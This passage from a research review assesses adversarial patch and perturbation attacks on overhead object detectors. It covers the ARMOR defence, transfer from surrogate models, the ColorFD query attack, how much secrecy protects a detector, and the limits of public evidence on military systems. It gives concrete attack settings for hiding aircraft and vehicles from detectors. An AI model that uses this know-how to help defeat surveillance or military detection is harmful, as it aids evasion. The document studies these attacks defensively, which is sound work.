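2. Turn everything outside the labelled boxes black, so that the detector has to rely on the cars themselves.
3. Mix the original images back in, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat every area that isn't black as a car.

ARMOR covers the middle of each car with a patch of random colours in all three phases. It doesn't optimise these patches against the detector, so it has no inner maximisation and isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, and the ceiling on transferred attacks doesn't apply to it.

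Wang and colleagues optimised one roof patch on the COWC model and used it against the fine-tuned detectors. This transfer setting is easy for the attacker because they have the victim's architecture, starting weights and training images. The defence-aware patches targeted each detector directly. The table includes partial versions of ARMOR, all trained with simulated weather, and gives average confidence on the cars.

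| Detector | Clean | Transferred patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| COWC model, no fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.14 (white-box) | 0.14 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| With random patches and phase 2 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| With random patches and phase 3 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gives little protection. The transferred patch lowers the fine-tuned detector's confidence by 0.60, almost three-quarters of the 0.82 lost to the defence-aware patch. The same patch lowers ARMOR's confidence by only 0.19, and a patch of random colours alone lowers it by 0.05. ARMOR also does better than three defences that process the image or add noise to it, under which confidence against the transferred patch is 0.31 to 0.48.

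The two detectors differ little in average precision (AP). With the transferred patch, AP is 0.99 for the ordinarily fine-tuned detector and 1.00 for ARMOR. With the defence-aware patches, it is 0.95 and 0.97. The fine-tuned detector misses the patched cars because their confidence scores fall below the usual threshold of 0.5, but it still ranks them above almost everything else in the scene. A much lower threshold would recover most of the cars on this street with few false alarms, although it might produce far more on unfamiliar footage. ARMOR has a real advantage for an operator with a fixed threshold, but that advantage looks smaller in AP than in confidence scores.

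The defence-aware result of 0.62 also overstates ARMOR's robustness. Wang and colleagues tried five changes to the attack, one at a time. Lowering the average detection score instead of the highest one reduced ARMOR's score to 0.52. Starting from a random pattern instead of the transferred patch reduced it to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. Combining the changes might lower it further, but even 0.48 is much better than ordinary fine-tuning's 0.14.

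There is no clear sign of masked gradients. The defence-aware patches do more damage than the transferred one, as expected if gradients aren't masked. Attacking through the sigmoid also left ARMOR at 0.57, lower than the 0.62 from attacking the logits, so sigmoid saturation doesn't seem to be making ARMOR look more robust than it is.

On drone footage of a car park, where the background keeps changing, the ordinarily fine-tuned detector scored 0.55 against the transferred patch and ARMOR scored 0.73. With random patches they scored 0.93 and 0.89, so covering the roof explains very little of the damage. On street images with simulated bad weather, ARMOR scored 0.61 against the transferred patch, compared with about 0.35 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also scored 0.78 against transferred patches placed around the car, although its training patches were all on the car.

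It is less certain why ARMOR works. Wang and colleagues argue that it learns simpler features that focus on the cars, and they compare its internal features with those of the COWC model. The estimated number of dimensions was 1.64 for ARMOR and 1.74 for the COWC model, a small difference relative to the spread of more than 0.5 for each. The comparison also leaves out the ordinarily fine-tuned detector, so any difference could come from fine-tuning in general. The tests of partial versions of ARMOR are better evidence, because they show that both the random patches and the masked backgrounds help.

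### Printed patches and a different detector

Wang and colleagues printed the transferred patch and attached it to the roof of a real car. The COWC model's average confidence fell to 0.01 and the ordinarily fine-tuned detector's to 0.38, while ARMOR's was 0.75. For both fine-tuned detectors, these results are close to the digital ones. But Wang and colleagues reported no results for a printed random patch, so the effect of the pattern can't be separated from the effect of covering the roof. They also reported none for a printed defence-aware patch, which would be a harder test for ARMOR.

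The researchers then filmed three palm-sized toy cars in motion to see whether blur would weaken the patch. The patch still lowered the ordinarily fine-tuned detector's confidence from 0.95 to 0.23, so blur didn't stop the attack. ARMOR's confidence fell only from 0.65 to 0.59, but it was already much lower than the other detector's without the patch. ARMOR's training may have made it rely on details of the cars that blur removes.

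Only one ARMOR experiment tests transfer to a different architecture. Wang and colleagues used the patch built on YOLOv3 against YOLOv11n, a far smaller and newer detector. The patch lowered the score of the version with ordinary fine-tuning from 0.66 to 0.55, while the ARMOR version stayed at 0.68. The version without fine-tuning scored only 0.12 on clean images, which is too low to measure the patch's effect.

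There was little transfer for ARMOR to stop, so this apparent success is weak evidence for it. The patch lowered the ordinarily fine-tuned YOLOv11n's confidence by only 0.11, and without a random patch for comparison, occlusion could explain much of that drop. There is no defence-aware patch for YOLOv11n either, so it's unclear how far a strong attack could lower its confidence. Building a patch on the fine-tuned YOLOv11n and testing a random one beside it would fill both gaps.

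### Do robust models make better surrogates?

An attacker can also use an adversarially trained model as the surrogate, which should help the attack transfer. A perturbation built on an ordinary network may exploit quirks of that one network. Adversarial training removes many of these quirks, so the attacker has to find changes that damage more basic features, which other networks are more likely to share.

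Experiments on classifiers support this idea. In Jiang and Chen's ImageNet tests, attacks without random resizing succeeded 76.0% of the time when built on an adversarially trained surrogate and 44.0% when built on an ordinary one.

For detectors, the closest evidence is the transfer test by Li, Chen and Hu. Perturbations built on robust surrogates transferred well to robust victims with different heads and backbones, but the test included no ordinary surrogates for comparison. The high transfer rates could come from the surrogates' robustness or from the similar training of all six detectors. The test also doesn't show how well these perturbations work against ordinary detectors, which are probably the more common target.

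A direct test would train two copies of an overhead detector, one normally and one adversarially, and use each to attack the same ordinary victims with the same budget. It should report results by object size, because adversarial training makes detectors worse at finding small objects and many attacks use only the objects the surrogate detects. An adversarially trained surrogate might therefore produce effective perturbations for large aircraft but miss many of the cars the attacker wants to hide.

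## How much does keeping a detector secret protect it?

Keeping a detector secret makes an attack less reliable, because the attacker has to guess which surrogate model to use and often can't check whether the result works. Secrecy protects less when the detector started from public weights or was trained on public images, since an attacker can get those too. It protects least when the attacker can send images to the running system and see the output.

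### From no access to full access

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attackers by their knowledge and capabilities, among other things. The two don't always go together. A customer of a commercial detection service may be able to query it without knowing anything about the underlying model, while a foreign military may know which architecture a rival uses but have no way to submit images to the rival's detector.

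Most studies test only the extremes of how much an attacker knows about the model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested five levels of knowledge. They trained a small convolutional classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny everyday photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with FGSM. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was 73%.

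| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The white-box attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 65 points and the black-box attack lowered it by 55, so complete secrecy reduced the loss by only 10 points. When the researchers blurred the black-box attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose to 20%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may vary from case to case, and a simple classifier of tiny photographs differs greatly from an overhead detector.

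Secrecy can give detectors far more protection. In the model aircraft benchmark, the CBA patch built on YOLOv5n defeated YOLOv5x, while the one built on YOLOv2 hardly affected that model. An attacker who knew only that the victim was a YOLO model could have chosen either patch.

### Weaknesses inherited from public models

An operator can keep a model's final weights secret even when its starting weights are public. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, tested what an attacker can do with the starting weights alone. They attacked scene classifiers for overhead images, not object detectors.

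The attacker in this study has a public network pretrained on ImageNet and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, but no overhead images and no knowledge of the victim's task. The attack picks a few of the network's neurons, the individual values in its features, and looks for one perturbation that pushes them far above their normal level on every photograph:

minimise the average of (tⱼ − φⱼ(x + δ))², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

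Here φⱼ is the value of neuron j, and tⱼ is its target value, about ten standard deviations above its mean. The budget ε is 16 on the 0–255 scale. The strongest version attacks 12 neurons whose values tend to vary together. A classifier built on the same network uses the same neurons, so the abnormal values can obscure the information about the scene.

The next table shows accuracy on AID, the set of Google Earth scenes that Xu and Ghamisi also used. "Other models" means public networks with a different architecture from the victim's. The averages are calculated from the individual scores.

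| Victim | Clean | Attack from its own starting model | Other models, average | Other models, most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.7% | 5.4% | 33.4% | 19.8% |
| ResNet50 | 90.4% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 20.0% |
| VGG11 | 89.8% | 16.1% | 20.5% | 18.9% |
| VGG19 | 87.4% | 8.9% | 39.7% | 24.1% |
| EfficientNet B0 | 85.0% | – | 35.2% | 21.2% |
| MobileNet V3 | 88.9% | – | 41.1% | 36.6% |

Knowing the starting model helps the attacker a great deal against ResNet50 and hardly at all against VGG11. An attacker who guesses the wrong starting model still does serious damage to all six classifiers. Bai and colleagues say these wrong-guess attacks involve models with no training in common, but the ResNet and VGG networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, so the attacker still benefited from shared pretraining data. The study also has no random-noise control, and its perturbation budget of 16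 is twice the usual 8.

Detectors may inherit less of this weakness than classifiers do. Bai and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each ResNet and the last three layers of each VGG network, so the victims were near-copies of the public models. A developer who updates the whole backbone changes the features the attack relies on. Arakelyan and colleagues found that public backbones made good surrogates under several kinds of fine-tuning, but they too tested classifiers. The closest result for an overhead detector comes from the ARMOR experiments, where a patch built on the starting model still worked well after ordinary fine-tuning, though that attacker also had the victim's training images.

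### What queries add

An attacker who can query the victim detector doesn't need to guess a surrogate. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu et al., August 2026) is a query attack designed for overhead detectors. It places four small squares of plain colour on each aircraft in an image and searches for the positions and colours that make the detector miss the aircraft.

ColorFD searches using differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate arrangements. In each round it mixes candidates into new ones, runs the victim detector on the altered images, and keeps the new candidates that lower the detector's scores. The score for each aircraft is the highest confidence among the boxes that still have the right class and overlap the aircraft enough. ColorFD therefore needs the detector's boxes, classes and confidence scores, but not its gradients or weights.

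An image often contains several aircraft, and a change that helps hide one may expose another. In an invented example, the current arrangement gives two aircraft scores of 0.7 and 0.2, a total of 0.9, and a new one gives them 0.3 and 0.8, a total of 1.1. An ordinary search would discard the new arrangement because its total is higher. ColorFD copies only the new squares on the first aircraft into the old arrangement and tests the mixture, which might score 0.3 and 0.2.

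The search can also start from a map of where colour changes affect the detector most. ColorFD makes this map by sliding a coloured window over the aircraft and recording how the detector's confidence changes. Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 407 aircraft in 100 images from DIOR, the overhead dataset that Ci and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of aircraft that each detector missed.

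| Condition | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Random noise | 7.1 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| Bbox-Att, an earlier query attack | 43.5 | 42.5 | 49.6 |
| AP-PA (white-box) | 69.5 | 59.0 | 89.4 |
| BADEI, a background attack (white-box) | 77.2 | 77.6 | 94.8 |
| ColorFD, whole aircraft searched | 71.5 | 70.8 | 95.1 |
| ColorFD, sensitive areas first | 78.9 | 79.6 | 88.2 |

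ColorFD did about as well as the white-box attacks without access to the model's weights. This result doesn't show that queries are as useful as weights, because ColorFD runs a new search for each image, while AP-PA uses one pattern for many images. A white-box attack tailored to each image would be a fairer comparison.

The attack also needs a lot of queries. Guo and colleagues plot the average number per image without listing totals, but their settings allow a rough estimate. They run 100 rounds with a population multiplier of 3, which in common software means a population three times the number of variables. If each square has two variables for position and three for colour, an aircraft with four squares has 20 variables and needs 60 candidates, or about 6,000 queries over 100 rounds. An image with four aircraft, the average in this test, would need about 24,000, and testing mixtures would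 add more. Guo and colleagues also note that some images needed several attempts. Mapping the sensitive areas takes many extra queries, although using a map averaged over similar aircraft avoids most of them.

Other query attacks need far fewer queries, at least on ground-level photographs. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) compared several on COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. Against YOLOv11, the Sparse-RS attack removed the detection in 76.9% of images with an average of 432 queries, while changing at most 0.5% of the image. The paper's own method, BlackCAtt, succeeded 58.2% of the time with an average of 133 queries, but it first used about 2,125 model calls per image to find the pixels that mattered.

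An operator could try to stop query attacks by hiding the detector's confidence scores. This would hinder ColorFD, whose search follows small drops in confidence, but it evidently wouldn't stop every query attack. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tested versions of BlackCAtt that received only boxes and labels. The best of them removed 32.7% of detections within a fixed limit on visible change, compared with 0.3% for random noise.

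Guo and colleagues also stuck coloured paper on four metal model aircraft and photographed them from a fixed position. YOLOv5u missed all four aircraft. The researchers acknowledge that the attack depends on stable imaging conditions, and a real attacker can't control the position of someone else's satellite. They didn't test whether squares optimised on one detector also fool another. The sensitive areas were similar on all three detectors, which is a reason to expect some transfer, but an attacker who can't query the target detector would need results from such a test before relying on transfer.

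### Attacking without feedback

Someone trying to hide an aircraft from a rival's military satellite usually can't run a query attack, because the images go to the rival's own computers and the attacker never sees the detector's boxes or scores. They can photograph the printed pattern with their own drone and run their own surrogate detectors on the photos. This tests whether the pattern survives printing and fools the surrogates, but not whether it fools the rival's detector.

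The attacker may not learn much from the rival's behaviour either. Suppose they think a pattern has a 40% chance of working, and that the rival visibly reacts to 10% of the aircraft it detects. If the rival doesn't react, the chance that the pattern worked rises only to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 43%

Even after ten images with no reaction, the chance that the pattern works is only 66%. This assumes that the pattern either always works or never does, and that the rival decides separately each time whether to react. A rival that has noticed the pattern may also stay quiet on purpose, and the attacker would not know if the rival had replaced its detector since the last image.

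In RAND's own outdoor test, Zhang and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches were built with full knowledge of the detectors and had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests. Outdoors, they stopped working when the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. An attacker who had seen only the digital results would have greatly overestimated how well the patches would work outdoors.

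### Average and worst surrogates

The case for secrecy is strongest when transfer is uneven and the attacker gets only one try. The attacker must commit to a surrogate model, an attack and a pattern, and the earlier results show that a poor choice can have almost no effect on the target detector. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise the US military to protect its training data and the details of its models.

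Reporting only average transfer assumes that the attacker picks a surrogate at random. In the AID table, perturbations from other architectures reduce ResNet50's accuracy to 33.5% on average, but those from ResNet18 reduce it to 20.0%. An attacker who guessed that the victim was a ResNet would probably have used ResNet18 or a similar surrogate. An operator therefore needs both the average, which estimates the risk from an uninformed attacker, and the result for the most damaging surrogate, which estimates the risk from an informed or lucky one.

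The worst result can worsen but never improve as the defender tests more surrogates, so a report should include the number tested. If the attack was run only once per surrogate, the worst result may partly reflect an unusually good optimisation run. Repeating the attack would show whether the result can be reproduced.

Trying many surrogates helps an attacker most when they can find out which one worked. The study of 60 deepfake detectors showed how large that advantage can be. Without feedback, the benefit depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose five patterns from different surrogates each have an independent 20% chance of working, and the attacker puts one on each of five aircraft. The chance of hiding at least one aircraft is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), but the chance of hiding all five is only 0.03% (0.2⁵).

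A detector's weights can also be stolen, which would let an attacker mount a white-box attack instead of a transfer attack. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. However, an intruder might not use perturbations. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), someone with access to the network often has more practical ways to attack the AI part of a system.

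One way to recover from a theft is to train several models on separate parts of the data and keep the spares in reserve. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found that splitting scarce training data made each model easier to fool. Under the same black-box attack, a model trained on all the CIFAR-10 data scored 18%, while models trained on a third of it scored 10% to 12%. The researchers therefore suggest the method only where theft is likely.

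### Would a second detector help?

An operator could instead run two different detectors on every image and raise an alert if either finds something. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pattern hides an object from detector A 60% of the time and from detector B 50% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. If A also misses every object that B misses, both miss it 50% of the time, the same as B alone.

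Assuming that two detectors fail independently overestimates the defender's protection, because perturbations transfer and detectors tend to fail on the same altered images. An attacker can also optimise a pattern against several surrogates at once to fool both detectors. Small, blurred or partly hidden aircraft are harder for every detector to find, so failures overlap even without an attack.

The second detector also adds false alarms. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 image tiles a day, ten of which contain an aircraft carrying the pattern, and each detector raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty tiles.

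| System | Patterned aircraft found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 5 | 100 |
| A or B, independent misses | 7 | 199 |
| A or B, fully overlapping misses | 5 | 199 |

The false alarms are assumed to be independent in both bottom rows. With independent misses, the operator finds two more aircraft but must check about 50 extra false alarms for each. That may be acceptable for a rare, important target but is far too many for routine vehicle counts. The fair comparison is with B alone at a lower confidence threshold, which would also find more aircraft and raise more false alarms. If lowering the threshold finds two more aircraft with fewer than 99 extra false alarms, the second detector isn't worth running.

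The choice of the second detector therefore matters. Two detectors with different heads but the same ResNet-50 backbone are a poor pair, judging by how well FFA's perturbations transferred among seven such detectors. Different backbones, pretraining and training data should further reduce the overlap in what they miss, although none of these differences alone has reliably stopped transfer. Researchers already run the same altered images through many detectors, so they could measure this overlap without new attacks by reporting how often each pair misses the same object, as well as each detector's average.

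In their RAND report, Zhang and colleagues similarly assume that a patch's failures are spread evenly through a video. They calculate that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, the detector would still find a moving vehicle in one frame in 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which would be enough to track it. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the failures probably cluster. The vehicle might stay hidden for a minute and then be visible for most of a second.

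A different kind of sensor is probably a better check on a camera-based detector than a second camera-based detector. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining cameras with radar and intercepted signals. There is no obvious reason why a printed pattern designed for a camera would affect radar, so the attacker would need a separate attack. In one of their simulations, adding small reflectors to vehicles cut a radar detector's mAP from 57% to 32%, but retraining on images with the reflectors brought it back to 56%.

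### Where the public evidence on military systems stops

No official document discussed here reports how often transferred attacks defeat a deployed military detector. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, notes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. It adds that there was no well-developed way to test AI systems already in use on the battlefield.

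The announcement introduced a 24-month programme to build a team that would attack military AI systems to find their weaknesses, starting with autonomous ground and aerial systems. The programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*, states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown". This is weak evidence that secrecy protects a detector, because the lack of a demonstrated attack could mean either that deployed systems are hard to fool or that nobody has tested them properly in public.

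FaRADAI (Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence) is Europe's best-known link between this research and defence. The European Union's factsheet *FaRADAI* (2022) describes a 42-month project with about €18.5 million from the European Defence Fund. Its members include the French research body CEA and the arms makers MBDA, Rheinmetall and Thales. The project helped fund the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, who work at CEA.

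That funding shows that European defence planners take the problem seriously, but it isn't evidence about the detectors their forces use. The factsheet lists the project's activities as studies, generating knowledge and integrating knowledge. Winter and colleagues tested public detectors on everyday photographs, and they state that their views don't necessarily reflect the European Union's.

The project's documents give one reason to doubt that secrecy will be enough. *FaRADAI*, a page by Indra, a Spanish defence company in the project, describes a severe lack of datasets for military operations. Developers who are short of data have a strong incentive to start from public weights, which an attacker can also download. Neither Indra's page nor the factsheet specifies which weights the project's models started from.
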